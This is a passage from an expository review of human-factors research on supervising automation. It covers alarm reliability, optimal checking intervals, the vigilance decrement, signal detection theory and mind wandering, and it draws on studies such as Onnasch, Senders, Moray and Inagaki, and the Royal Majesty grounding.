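People do adjust where they look when they have only one automated system to judge. In *Operators' Adaption to Unreliability of Alarm Systems*, Onnasch, Ruff and Manzey divided 65 students into five groups and gave four of the groups alarms of differing reliability for the battery's gauges. The alarms never sounded falsely but missed some of the 16 faults in each ten-minute block. Over three blocks, students with the two most reliable alarms spent relatively little time looking at the gauges and more looking at the tracking task. Students with the least reliable alarm looked at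 the gauges more and more, as did those with no alarm.

After the second block, the students estimated how reliable their alarm was. Their estimates partly test the loop's assumption that a machine looks better than it is when people miss its failures. The third column of the table, calculated from the detection rates, shows how reliable the alarm would have seemed to someone who counted only the faults that they or the alarm had caught.

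| Actual reliability | Silent faults that students detected | Reliability judged from known faults | Students' average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68.75% | 75% | 75% | 67% |
| 75% | 71% | 81% | 72% |
| 87.5% | 58% | 92% | 80% |
| 93.75% | 51% | 97% | 87% |

The students with the best alarm missed about half of its failures, yet they underestimated its reliability. So people can miss failures without overrating a machine, at least in the first 20 minutes. But the estimates are still consistent with the loop. In every group, they were 8 to 12 points below the reliability implied by the known faults. The students may have judged the alarm by what they had seen and then lowered their ratings, because failures are memorable or because people avoid the top of a percentage scale. If so, they would have rated it even lower had they seen every failure.

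Students appeared to catch a steadily smaller share of the faults the alarm missed as the alarm got better, but the differences were not statistically significant. The best alarm missed only one fault per block, so each student in that group had just three chances to catch one.

The experiment also shows that a wider monitoring gap does not necessarily mean a worse outcome. Students with the worst alarm were much more watchful than those with the best, but student and alarm together caught only 92% of all faults, compared with about 97% with the best alarm. Onnasch and colleagues cite a 2007 review of 22 studies by Wickens and Dixon, which also found that people and automation together did better as the automation improved, even if the people did worse. When reliability was below about 70%, people did better without automation. An employer who counted only the failures that supervisors missed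 could prefer a bad alarm to a good one.

### How workload and trust might combine

Trust may affect monitoring mostly when a supervisor has several tasks. Someone with a single task has little to gain by looking away from it, so even a trusting supervisor will mostly keep watching. Extra tasks force a choice about what to neglect, and trust can affect that choice. A supervisor who thinks the automation is reliable on its own will stop checking the gauges first, while a wary one may keep checking them and let the target drift a little in the tracking task.

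This would explain why, in the 1993 study, whether the automation was constant or variable made a difference when people had three tasks but not when they had one. It would also be consistent with Karpinsky's and Zhang and Yang's results, since a heavy enough load could reduce how much people look at the automation at every level of trust. And it may help explain why trust and monitoring are only weakly correlated across people, if some studies gave participants too little work to make them choose between tasks.

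The evidence from 1993 is weaker than it looks, though, because people who had only the gauges to watch detected nearly every failure, which left no room for a difference between constant and variable automation to appear. Those with constant automation might have looked less often and still caught everything, since a glance every ten seconds was enough. An eye tracker, or faults that lasted only two or three seconds, could have revealed this. Foroughi's results also count somewhat against the idea, because people under a high workload had good reason to favour the least reliable display and, on the whole, did not.

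Workload may also start the loop and trust keep it going, if a supervisor misses failures during a busy week and ends it trusting the automation more. Researchers could test this by making the other tasks hard for an hour and then easy again, with automation that fails silently throughout. If people looked away only because they were busy, they should go back to checking as soon as the tasks get easier. If trust is keeping the loop going, they should still check less than a group that was never busy, and rate the automation more highly.

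## Whether infrequent monitoring is a rational use of attention

People with several tasks have to leave something unwatched, and a machine that rarely fails may be the best thing to leave. In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that researchers had been too quick to call this complacency, and Moray took the argument further in 2003. They objected to treating a missed failure as evidence of bad monitoring, because even a perfect monitor would miss some failures.

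### Why a missed failure does not prove complacency

The argument starts from the limits of attention. *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a report for NASA by Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), points out that when sources of information are far enough apart, an observer has to sample them in turn because the eyes can fixate only one at a time. Senders and colleagues thought attention probably works much the same way even when the eyes don't have to move, partly because people respond more slowly when more things might happen. In one early experiment they cite, reaction time rose from 187 milliseconds with one possible stimulus to 622 with ten.

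Time spent looking at the automation is therefore time taken from something else. An operator should look often at a display that changes quickly or on which a missed event would have serious consequences, and seldom at a reliable machine, since it will nearly always be working.

Even a supervisor who followed the best schedule perfectly would miss some failures. Suppose the best schedule is to check the display every 20 minutes, and a certain fault shows for only five minutes. The supervisor will miss three-quarters of these faults. Someone investigating a missed fault would find that it was plainly displayed and that the supervisor never looked at it, but couldn't tell from this whether the supervisor had been checking every 20 minutes or every three hours.

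Moray and Inagaki concluded that calling an operator complacent requires comparing how often the operator looked with how often an ideal operator would have looked. In Moray's terms, an operator who looks less often than the ideal is complacent, one who looks more often is sceptical, and one who looks at the ideal rate is eutactic, from the Greek for "well ordered". In a passage that Aerossurance quotes, Moray and Inagaki also object that calling an operator complacent "is to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the fault may lie with poor design.

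The logic is hard to dispute, but it also means that without an ideal rate of monitoring, nobody can say that an operator who missed a failure was monitoring well.

### Senders's dials

Moray's idea of an ideal rate builds on experiments that John Senders ran in the 1960s. Senders borrowed the sampling theorem from communications engineering. If a signal contains no movement faster than W cycles per second (its bandwidth), readings taken at least 2W times per second are enough to reconstruct all of it. For a pointer that swings back and forth once every ten seconds, an observer needs to look at least every five seconds. An observer who looked only every ten seconds would always see the pointer in the same place and think it was standing still.

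*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested whether people look at dials this often. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a randomly moving pointer crossed a limit, while a camera filmed their eyes. The number of looks per second at each dial rose with its bandwidth, W, in an almost perfectly straight line (0.05 + 2.44W). When Senders later had five high school students watch six dials, the line was again nearly perfectly straight, but much flatter (0.18 + 0.61W). The table compares these lines with the theorem.

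| Dial | Looks per second by the theorem | Looks per second by Senders's line |
|---|---|---|
| Slowest of four (0.08 Hz) | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Fastest of four (0.64 Hz) | 1.28 | 1.61 |
| Slowest of six (0.03 Hz) | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Fastest of six (0.48 Hz) | 0.96 | 0.47 |

The bandwidths in each set add up to 1.2 Hz, so by the theorem each set needed 2.4 looks per second. Going by the fitted lines, the students made about 3.1 looks per second at the four dials and 1.8 at the six. With six dials, they looked at the slowest one three times as often as needed and at the fastest one half as often as needed. Senders suggested that people forget what the slow dials showed and look at them again. Someone who can read a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only half as many looks, which might justify looking less often at the fast dials. But Eisma and colleagues point out that this can't explain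 why the two experiments gave such different lines.

People adjust how often they check a display to how quickly it changes, but not perfectly. Moray would call checking slow-changing displays too often "scepticism", and it leaves an operator less time for the ones that change quickly.

### Looking when something seems about to happen

In their 1966 report, Senders and colleagues suggested that how soon people look again depends on what they saw last time, so the intervals between looks vary. A pointer close to its limit deserves another look sooner than one far from it. They listed this idea as untested because nobody could yet record eye movements and pointer positions together.

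Half a century later, Eisma and colleagues showed 86 university students seven 90-second videos of six dials with the same bandwidths as Senders's, and asked them to press the space bar whenever a pointer crossed its limit. The relationship between a dial's bandwidth and how much students looked at it was very similar to the one Senders found. But the chance that a student would look at a dial also depended on its pointer's angle and speed at that moment, so the students were not sampling at fixed intervals. Their sampling was closer to the theorem's predictions when the fast dials were in the middle of the screen than in the corners.

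Eisma and colleagues interpret these results with a model of scanning by Christopher Wickens and colleagues, called SEEV after its four factors. People are more likely to look at something if it stands out (salience), if looking takes little movement of the eyes or head (effort), if they expect something to change there (expectancy), and if missing a change would have serious consequences (value). The students' behaviour fits the first three factors. The experiment couldn't test value because all the dials mattered equally.

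An ideal observer would also consider expectancy and value, and would consider effort to the extent that looking takes time. Salience is more troublesome because a flashing light about something trivial can draw the eyes away from important text in small letters. A designer can correct this without asking more of the operator.

Value matters most for supervising reliable automation, since failures are rare but may be disastrous, but there is less evidence about it. In 1950s research on where pilots look, Paul Fitts and colleagues took the number of looks at an instrument as a sign of its importance. Moray suspected that pilots looked most at the fastest pointers, but nobody could check because Fitts hadn't recorded the readings. Michael Fleetwood tested the effect of value more directly by giving people different numbers of points for catching events on different dials. He found that this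 changed how long they looked at each dial, though his three experiments had only five participants each.

The sampling theorem also applies less well to supervising automation than to watching dials, because it assumes a signal that changes no faster than a known rate. When a GPS cable separates, the change is sudden, comes after years without one, and isn't hinted at by any earlier reading. Looking again sooner when a pointer nears its limit works for a tank that is slowly running dry, but not for a machine that seems healthy until it fails without warning. Deciding how often to check such a machine requires knowing how often it fails and how serious the consequences of a failure are.

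### A cost-based answer

Jaime Carbonell developed an early model of this kind in the 1960s. In his model, instruments queue for the operator's attention, and looking at one means risking that another has crossed its limit. The best choice is the instrument with the highest current risk, which is the harm that crossing its limit would cause multiplied by the chance that it has done so since the last look.

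A single machine illustrates the same reasoning. Suppose each check costs c, the machine fails λ times per hour on average, and an undetected failure costs L per hour. The supervisor checks every τ hours, and each check reveals any failure that has occurred.

Checks then cost c/τ per hour. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two checks, so on average it lasts half the interval, or τ/2 hours, before the supervisor finds it. Failures therefore cost λ × L × τ/2 per hour, and the total is:

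cost per hour = c/τ + λLτ/2

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where its slope is zero, which means −c/τ² + λL/2 = 0, or:

τ = √(2c/λL)

If a check costs 1, the machine fails on average once in 100 hours (λ = 0.01) and an undetected failure costs 50 per hour, the best interval between checks is √(2/(0.01 × 50)), or 2 hours. If failures become ten times rarer, the best interval rises to about 6.3 hours. The table shows the total cost per hour for several intervals.

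| Check every | One failure in 100 hours | One failure in 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 1.25 | 1.03 |
| 2 hours | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| 4 hours | 1.25 | 0.35 |
| 6.3 hours | 1.73 | 0.32 |
| 10 hours | 2.60 | 0.35 |

An ideal supervisor takes longer to notice each failure of the better machine, about 3.2 hours on average instead of 1. Each failure therefore causes a loss of about 158 instead of 50. But the better machine fails once in 1,000 hours instead of ten times, so the expected loss from failures falls from 500 to 158. We should therefore expect slower detection of a better machine's failures from good monitoring as well as from complacency.

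The formula also limits how much infrequent checking this excuse can justify. Checking should fall with the square root of the failure rate, so a machine that fails a tenth as often should be checked about a third as often. A supervisor who instead cut checking tenfold, from every 2 hours to every 20, would have a total loss of 0.55 per hour, exactly the same as one who kept checking every 2 hours.

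Someone who checks twice or half as often as they should loses only 25% more than someone who checks at the best interval. Because a small error in the interval makes so little difference, supervisors have little chance of finding the best one by trial and error, and researchers would struggle to tell from results alone whether someone had found it.

Supervisors can apply the formula only to the failure rate they believe a machine has. If the trust-monitoring loop has led them to believe that it fails a quarter as often as it does, they will check it half as often as they should, even though they apply the formula correctly. Their infrequent checking then results from both the loop and rational allocation.

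### The formula applied to the Royal Majesty

The formula can be applied, very roughly, to the grounding of the Royal Majesty. The officers had three and a half years of good service from GPS, about 30,000 hours, before it failed unnoticed, which suggests a rate of one failure per 30,000 hours. The ship grounded after about 33 hours of undetected failure, at a loss of $7 million, or about $210,000 per hour. If comparing the GPS with Loran-C used a dollar's worth of an officer's time, the best interval between comparisons would be about half an hour. If such failures were a hundred times rarer, the best interval would be a little over five hours, which would still have meant six comparisons between the failure and the grounding.

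These numbers are open to two objections. The failure rate comes from the same accident it is used to judge, and the loss didn't build up hour by hour, since being off course did no harm until the ship came near land. But an officer who reasoned from the second objection would have saved the comparisons for the approach to Nantucket, and the NTSB concluded that no deliberate cross-checking took place at all. A check that costs a dollar is worth making even against a very unlikely disaster, so the officers are hard to describe as eutactic.

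They may still have acted sensibly from their own point of view, because the person checking seldom bears the whole loss. If a supervisor bears only a hundredth of it, the best checking interval for the supervisor is ten times as long as the best interval for everyone combined. Applying Moray's test therefore requires deciding whose losses count, since monitoring could be rational for the operator and still far too infrequent for the passengers.

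### Bagheri and Jamieson's sampling model

Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) tried to supply the missing standard for a laboratory task in *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*. They modelled a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. In their model, the best way to sample the displays did not depend on how reliable the automation was.

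Bagheri and Jamieson then applied the model to existing data. People using automation with constant, high reliability monitored less efficiently than the others, so they were further from the best strategy, but their efficiency improved over time. Bagheri and Jamieson consider this inconsistent with the idea that complacency caused the poor monitoring.

What happens to an undetected failure can explain why an optimal checking rate that doesn't depend on reliability seems to contradict the square-root formula. In the formula, the failure lasts until the next check and does more damage the longer it lasts. In the Multi-Attribute Task Battery, a stray pointer returns to normal after ten seconds, so all that matters is whether the operator looks within those ten seconds.

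A separate calculation uses the fault rates from the 1993 experiment to estimate the chance that a look at a random moment would catch a fault the automation had missed. The more reliable automation missed two faults in ten minutes. Each was visible for ten seconds, so a missed fault was visible for 20 of the 600 seconds, and a random look had a 1 in 30 chance of catching one. The less reliable automation missed seven faults, which raises the chance to about 1 in 9.

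Someone who thinks catching a fault is worth more than 30 looks should look every ten seconds with either system. Each additional look is worth the effort until the looks are ten seconds apart. At that interval they catch every fault, so looking more often adds nothing. Reliability changes the best strategy only for someone who values a catch at between 9 and 30 looks. That person should look every ten seconds with the worse automation and never with the better.

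This depends on looks being evenly spaced, and Eisma and colleagues found that people do not space them evenly. If looks come at random moments, some are wasted because they fall close together. The best rate then does rise with the number of failures, but slowly. For someone who thinks catching a failure is worth the effort of 300 looks, the best rate is about 14 looks a minute with the better automation and 21 with the worse, although the worse one fails three and a half times as often.

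A model based on Senders's theorem would also omit reliability, since the gauges move at the same speed however reliably the computer monitors them. If faults disappear quickly, the participants in Foroughi's experiment may have been quite sensible to divide their attention equally among displays of different reliability.

None of this shows that the participants in the 1993 experiment were eutactic, meaning that they monitored as often as was optimal. Those whose automation had constant reliability caught far fewer faults than those whose automation varied in reliability, though both groups did about equally well on their other tasks. On average, the automation missed the same number of faults in both conditions, so its failure rate can't justify the difference in monitoring. Closer monitoring might have taken effort that the tracking and fuel scores did not show, but that effort would have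 to be large to justify missing two faults in three.

Bagheri and Jamieson report that monitoring improved over time, which counts against the feedback loop, since the loop predicts that monitoring will get worse as a machine keeps working. The improvement is weaker evidence against the claim that people were complacent, meaning that they monitored below the best rate, because they could have started well below that rate and then improved. The 1993 data, by contrast, support the feedback loop, because the gap between the constant and variable groups widened over the session.

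### Full verification as the standard

Parasuraman and Manzey answered Moray and Inagaki in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They accepted that judging complacency requires a standard for how much checking is enough, and argued that experiments with diagnostic aids provide one. To verify an aid's diagnosis, an operator has to open a known set of readings, and anyone who opens fewer is checking too little. Bahner and colleagues found in 2008 that people fell short of this standard, and the students in the later spacecraft experiment also fell short by a small margin.

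The reply answers the charge of circularity because the experimenters set the standard for checking before anyone makes a mistake. The computer records every reading the operator opens, so the operator's checking can be judged independently of whether they missed a failure. But Moray asked for the best rate of checking, and checking everything is best only if each check takes little enough time and effort.

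Suppose the aid is wrong in one case out of 21, as it was for students who got 20 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Checking every diagnosis saves time overall if a wrong one wastes more than 21 times as long as a check takes. For a ten-second check, that is three and a half minutes. Endangering a space crew's oxygen supply is far worse than losing three and a half minutes, so checking every diagnosis was probably close to the best policy in this experiment. If the aid erred once in 10,000 cases, the same check would be worthwhile only if a mistake were as bad as losing about 28 hours.

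The last reading in a set is harder to justify than the first. Suppose one reading would expose nine out of ten wrong diagnoses. If that reading matches the aid's diagnosis, the chance that the aid is wrong drops from 1 in 21 to about 1 in 200. Opening a second reading is worthwhile only if a mistake would be at least 200 times as bad as the effort of opening it. An operator who skips it may be making a sensible judgement, but would count as complacent under a standard that requires checking every reading.

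By telling the students to cross-check every diagnosis, the experimenters also gave them a duty to do so, however much time and effort it took. Employers often have good reasons to impose such a duty, particularly when operators don't know how often the automation fails or bear little of the loss when it does. But whether people fulfil that duty is a separate question from whether they use their attention well.

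### Is complacency a scientific concept?

Some critics think a better standard would not fix the concept of complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, use it as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that sounds like an explanation. They argue that researchers substitute one label for another instead of breaking a large idea into measurable parts, that nothing can prove the idea wrong, and that people apply it beyond the situations it was meant for.

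The word's use in accident investigation supports the last complaint. Aerossurance gives examples that have little to do with monitoring automation, including a pilot who doubled his rate of climb at the request of the cabin crew, and an army inquiry that described a whole organisation's approach to parachuting as complacent. In the UK Rail Accident Investigation Branch's review of accidents and near misses involving track workers since 2005, "complacency and over familiarity" was the most common classification. It applied to 75% of them, so it gives investigators little help in telling one case from another.

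Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens replied in 2008, defending the related concepts of trust in automation, mental workload, and situation awareness, which is a person's grasp of what is going on around them. They argued that many experiments support these concepts, that researchers can measure them through behaviour, bodily signals and people's own reports, and that they are distinct from performance. They also rejected the charge that the concepts cannot be falsified.

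Their reply is convincing for trust. Researchers can measure trust separately from performance by asking people about it, and the weak correlations between trust and checking show that a claim about trust can turn out to be wrong. The reply doesn't automatically apply to complacency, because researchers have often inferred complacency from the missed failure itself. Dekker and Hollnagel's objection to complacency is much the same as Moray and Inagaki's, and researchers can answer both by specifying in advance how often operators should check. Bagheri and Jamieson compared behaviour with such a standard and concluded that complacency was not the cause, which shows that evidence can count against the idea.

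Dekker and Hollnagel recommend that researchers focus less on uncertain, inferred states of mind and more on characteristics of performance. This seems right for complacency, since a record of how often someone checked is more useful than a judgment about their attitude. But researchers who stopped measuring states of mind altogether could no longer test whether trust reduces checking.

Gemma Innes-Jones, a safety consultant whose 2012 paper Aerossurance summarises, would replace the word "complacency" with two questions: whether the person perceived the risk, and whether they were willing to tolerate it. In the cost formula, the first concerns whether the supervisor estimates the failure rate correctly, and the second concerns how they weigh the loss against the effort of checking. The two problems need different remedies. After a near miss at Bessacarr in England in 2015, a team of track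 workers agreed that complacency had played a part. They had walked back from the site that morning with trains still running and without incident, so they assumed the same walk would be safe after lunch. They misjudged a rare danger on the basis of one uneventful walk, a specific mistake that the word "complacency" obscures.

Hollnagel and Dekker have since widened their criticism to human factors as a whole, which they say tends to treat people as components of a system. The same objection applies to Moray's ideal observer, because it specifies how a human component ought to perform. The specification can still protect operators from unfair blame. If no one can keep up the best rate of checking for a job alongside their other duties, whoever designed the job is responsible for the failures that operators miss.

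## Why people miss failures even when they are looking

People can look straight at a display and miss what it shows, and they can watch well for twenty minutes and then start to miss more. The formula for how often to check a machine leaves out these lapses, because it assumes that a check reveals any failure that has occurred. Psychologists have studied such lapses since the 1940s, often in tasks without automation, where trust in a machine can't be the cause.

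### The vigilance decrement

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force realised that its radar operators became less efficient during a shift. *Performance-linked visual feedback slows response times during a sustained attention task* describes a test of this problem that the psychologist Norman Mackworth devised in 1948. A black pointer moved around a blank clock face in short, equal steps for two hours. People had to respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance, and after about 30 minutes they began to miss more of these jumps. This decline in detection over time is called the vigilance decrement. It can begin within five minutes on some demanding tasks, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*.

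The loop between trust and monitoring would also lead supervisors to miss more failures later in a shift, so a decline over time doesn't show which explanation is right. The effect of interruptions is better evidence. Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, report that a telephone call or a half-hour break could reduce or eliminate the decline in Mackworth's experiments. Telling people how well they were doing also helped, but urging them to be especially attentive did not. A supervisor learns nothing about the machine from a telephone call, so the loop doesn't explain why a call would restore detection.

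The vigilance decrement can't fully explain why people miss failures, though. In the 1993 experiment with the task battery, people using automation with constant reliability missed far more failures than people using automation with variable reliability, although both groups kept watch for the same length of time.

The decrement also seems to occur only when the signal disappears. The psychologist Donald Broadbent reviewed the early studies and concluded that detection does not decline when the signal stays in view. A double jump of Mackworth's pointer lasts only an instant, but the letters SOL and DR stayed on the Royal Majesty's GPS screen for more than 30 hours while several officers took turns on watch. Time on watch is therefore a poor explanation for their mistake.

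### What changes when detection falls

Someone who reports fewer signals may have become worse at telling signals from noise, or just more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory, which vigilance researchers took up in the early 1960s, separates these possibilities by counting false alarms as well as hits. It measures sensitivity, or d′, as follows:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

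Here z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The theory's other main quantity is the criterion, which is how strong the evidence must be before a person reports a signal. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways the hit rate could fall from 80% to 60%.

| | Hits | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 80% | 5% | 2.5 |
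| Later, with a stricter criterion | 60% | 1.3% | 2.5 |
| Later, with signals harder to tell from noise | 60% | 5% | 1.9 |
| Later, not attending a quarter of the time | 60% | 3.75% | 2.0 |

Researchers proposed all three explanations in 1963. Broadbent and Margaret Gregory attributed the decrement to a stricter criterion, while Jane Mackworth and a colleague attributed it to a loss of sensitivity. Jerison and Pickett emphasised the observer's decisions about whether to attend to the display.

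A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues seemed to support the loss of sensitivity explanation. Sensitivity fell in the vast majority of the 138 experimental conditions it covered, which came from 42 studies, with an average effect size of 0.71. But Klein and Feltmate describe two reasons for doubt. First, many vigilance studies record so few false alarms to begin with that the number can't fall much further, so a stricter criterion will look like a loss of sensitivity. Second, lapses of attention can be mistaken for a loss of sensitivity, as in the last row of the table, where the person recognises signals as well as ever whenever they are paying attention.

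A supervisor with a stricter criterion notices an odd reading but dismisses it. This is closer to what the Royal Majesty's second officer did when the lookouts reported unexpected lights.

### Why attention fades

Theories of the vigilance decrement differ mainly on whether watching is too hard or too easy. In overload theories, watching for rare signals is demanding and uses up a limited mental resource faster than people can replenish it. In underload theories, it is so monotonous that people start responding automatically or thinking about something else.

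*HD-tDCS mitigates the executive vigilance decrement only under high cognitive demands* explains that the overload and underload accounts make opposite predictions about a harder task. If watching depletes a resource, performance should decline more steeply on a harder task, but if boredom is the problem, it should decline more steeply on an easier one. Experiments have supported both accounts. *Conflict and control in error monitoring during sustained visual discrimination* cites a study supporting overload, in which accuracy fell more over time when people had to keep locations in mind. Evidence for underload includes the finding that people who describe themselves as more mindless do worse at watching for infrequent targets.

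Each theory also leaves some facts hard to explain. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox* (2025), object that a depleted resource doesn't explain why performance drops so soon or why it recovers after a brief break. Mackworth's telephone call is a good example, since it's hard to see how a call could restore a depleted resource. They also point out that mindlessness doesn't easily explain lapses in complex, engaging tasks that people can't do automatically.

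Resource-control theory, a compromise that Thomson and colleagues proposed in 2015, holds that people lose some of their control over attention rather than attention itself. Keeping one's mind on a dull task means continually suppressing other thoughts. The ability to do this weakens with time, so more of their attention goes to daydreams. Sharpe and Tyndall think that even this theory does not fully explain why lapses are inevitable. In *Advances in vigilance research*, Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026) still treat the cause of the vigilance decrement as a central problem after more than 75 years of work.

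### Is perfect attention impossible?

Sharpe and Tyndall argue that perfect sustained attention is impossible for anyone, however skilled or motivated. Attention seems to rise and fall several times a second, and with it how well the brain processes information. Some brain cells adapt to continued activity and need time to recover. People also have to refresh their goals from time to time, which briefly takes their attention off the task.

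Sharpe and Tyndall consider several apparent exceptions to the limits on attention, including elite soldiers, experienced meditators, people absorbed in an activity they enjoy, and people taking the stimulant modafinil. All of them may sustain attention for unusually long. But Sharpe and Tyndall argue that even elite performers show lapses when researchers examine them closely, so these performers are managing the limits rather than escaping them.

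This is a convincing argument that attention can't be perfect, but it explains less about the monitoring gap. A dip in attention lasting a fraction of a second won't make anyone miss a pointer that stays out of range for ten seconds. In the 1993 experiment, people who had only the gauges to watch detected nearly every failure, though their attention presumably dipped like everyone else's. The lapses that matter to a supervisor last at least as long as the signal. Because perfect attention is impossible, some gap will remain even without the loop, but it need not be large.

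### Why rare failures are easier to miss

People also miss rare things in pictures they can study for as long as they like. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and cut the share of images containing one from 50% to 1%, misses rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Radiologists and airport security screeners show the same effect. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that only three or four in every thousand women screened for breast cancer in North America have it.

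Part of the effect arises because searchers require stronger evidence when targets are rare, which can be reasonable. Suppose a miss and a false alarm are equally bad. If half of all images contain a target, a searcher should report one whenever the evidence is more likely with a target than without. If only 1% do, the evidence should be at least 99 times more likely with a target. But missing a tumour or a broken navigation system is usually far worse than a false alarm, so searchers should usually report targets on weaker evidence than this.

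A more reliable machine fails less often, and the rarity of its failures could explain why people monitor it poorly, regardless of how much they trust it. Bailey and Scerbo found that people detected fewer failures as reliability rose to 99.7%, which could reflect this effect, the loop, or both. The experiment by Bowden and colleagues doesn't separate the two either, because telling people to expect few failures may make their criterion for reporting one stricter, whatever it does to their trust.

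In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested whether people miss rare targets because their minds are elsewhere. Sixty people each did 1,420 online searches for a letter T among Ls. The T was present in 10% of searches for one group and 50% for the other. After a quarter of the searches, they answered a question about whether they had been thinking about the search or something else.

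People missed more targets when their minds had wandered. Once the statistical models included mind wandering, adding target rarity hardly improved their predictions. Dewis and colleagues still concluded that rarity probably has some direct effect, partly because the best models performed only slightly better than the others and partly because two decades of research would be hard to explain otherwise.

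The reports of mind wandering also call for caution because people may have based them partly on how each search turned out, even though the experimenters gave no feedback on their answers. The group with rare targets reported more mind wandering on searches that contained a target, but not clearly more on searches that didn't. Nobody knew in advance which kind of search was coming, so boredom should have affected both.

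### Mind wandering and reliable automation

In *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian (2017) suggested that trusting a machine may free people to think about other things. They allowed that mind wandering might come first and make complacency more likely. They cite an experiment by Casner and Schooler in which pilots flew landing approaches in a simulator. With more automation and nothing to do, the pilots tended to think about unrelated matters instead of planning ahead.

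The same researchers then tested the idea directly in *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* (Gouraud, Delorme and Berberian, 2018). Sixteen volunteers from a French aerospace laboratory supervised an autopilot that steered a drone around obstacles on a radar screen. Each did two sessions of about 50 minutes on separate days, one with a fairly reliable autopilot and the other with an unreliable one. They clicked to acknowledge each manoeuvre and pressed another button if the drone was about to hit something. About every two minutes, they answered questions on a second screen about where their attention had been, how much they trusted the system, and how much mental effort the task required.

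| Average per person | Reliable autopilot | Unreliable autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong manoeuvres, of 67 | 5 | 27 |
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.82 | 2.93 |
| Mental demand, from 1 to 5 | 1.66 | 1.88 |
| Wrong manoeuvres caught | 4.6 | 23.4 |

(The paper's text swaps the labels for the last row, but nobody can have caught 23 errors by an autopilot that made five.)

People clearly trusted the reliable autopilot more, as Gouraud and colleagues intended. But they were not significantly more likely to think about unrelated things with it, and their trust was about the same whether or not their minds had wandered. Thoughts unrelated to the task did increase over time, from 30% of reports in the first ten minutes to 47% in the last ten, with no sign that the rise depended on the autopilot.

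This is the clearest evidence that supervisors' attention can fade independently of trust. If the loop worked mainly by letting trusting people daydream, the reliable autopilot should have produced more daydreaming. But the sample was small, so the study could have missed a moderate difference. The volunteers were also new to the system, and Gouraud and colleagues suggest that complacency may take longer to develop.

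People in the study caught about nine in ten of the wrong manoeuvres with either autopilot, although their minds were often elsewhere, so the study doesn't show that mind wandering caused them to miss failures. An orange circle appeared around any obstacle the drone came too close to, which probably helped, and having to acknowledge every manoeuvre may have kept bringing their attention back to the screen. When their thoughts were unrelated to the task, their pupils were smaller (3.75 mm on average, compared with 3.93 mm when they were focused) and they blinked more, which suggests that they were taking in less.

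### Waiting and tiring

A supervisor may be slow because nothing has happened for a while, or because the shift has been long. Ficarella, Maille and colleagues (2026), in *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, tried to distinguish these two causes. Twelve people watched an autopilot's altitude, speed, heading and flap settings for about 90 minutes. Whenever one of these settings changed substantially, they judged whether it had moved in the same direction as the previous change, as the autopilot's rule required. The gaps between changes varied unpredictably from 8 to 92 seconds. Ficarella and colleagues treated long gaps as a cause of disengagement and time on the task as a cause of falling vigilance, and recorded eye movements in the four seconds before each change.

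| | After longer gaps | Later in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Response time | Slower | No clear change |
| Rapid eye movements | Fewer | No clear change |
| Fixations | Fewer and longer | Shorter |
| Blinks | Slightly fewer | More and longer |

Waiting had small effects. By the model's estimates, people responded about a quarter of a second more slowly after the longest gap than after the shortest, and moved their eyes about 10% less. Blinks increased by roughly 60% between the first and last tenths of the session. Eyelids also seemed to droop, though this result became uncertain once the analysis allowed for differences between people.

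The loop between trust and checking doesn't easily explain why people were slower after longer waits. Trust that builds up over a session would be about the same after an 80-second gap as after a 10-second gap that came a minute later, yet people were slower after the 80-second gap. The wait itself must have slowed them, perhaps because their thoughts drifted or they were less ready to respond.

Vigilance may have fallen without doing much harm. People blinked more and for longer as the session went on, but they were right about 90% of the time throughout. A break halfway may have helped. More importantly, people gave no answer on about 10% of trials, and Ficarella and colleagues left those trials out of the analysis. A supervisor who misses a failure also gives no answer, so the analysis shows how waiting affects how quickly people respond but provides little evidence about failures they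 miss entirely.

The eye movements would probably give an employer little warning that a supervisor has disengaged. From eye data recorded just before each change, a computer could correctly predict whether the response would be fast or slow at most 56% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

### Looking without seeing

All these lapses can happen while a person is looking at the display. Singh moved the task battery's automated gauges to the centre of the screen and people still missed failures, but they could look at the tracking task instead of the gauges. In 1997 Duley and colleagues laid the gauges over the tracking task. People still missed failures, and the distance between the two tasks can't have been the reason. However, they may not have looked directly at the gauges, and a person following a moving target may filter out whatever lies on top of it.

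The spacecraft experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues provides better evidence because its computer logged which readings the students opened. As soon as each student accepted or rejected the aid's final wrong diagnosis, the program stopped and the experimenters asked what the readings had shown. The table covers the 11 students who accepted that diagnosis.

| What the 11 students had done | Students |
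|---|---|
| Opened only some of the necessary readings | 6 |
| Opened them all but could not report them correctly | 4 |
| Opened them all, reported them correctly, and accepted the diagnosis anyway | 1 |

Three of the four who could not report the readings said the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, when it was much lower. The fourth had looked at two readings but could not recall the key clue, which was how they related to each other. The student who remembered everything could not give a clear reason for accepting the diagnosis.

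Only four of the 77 students who caught the error could not recall everything they had checked. A difference that large (four out of five compared with four out of 77) would arise by chance about once in 5,000 times.

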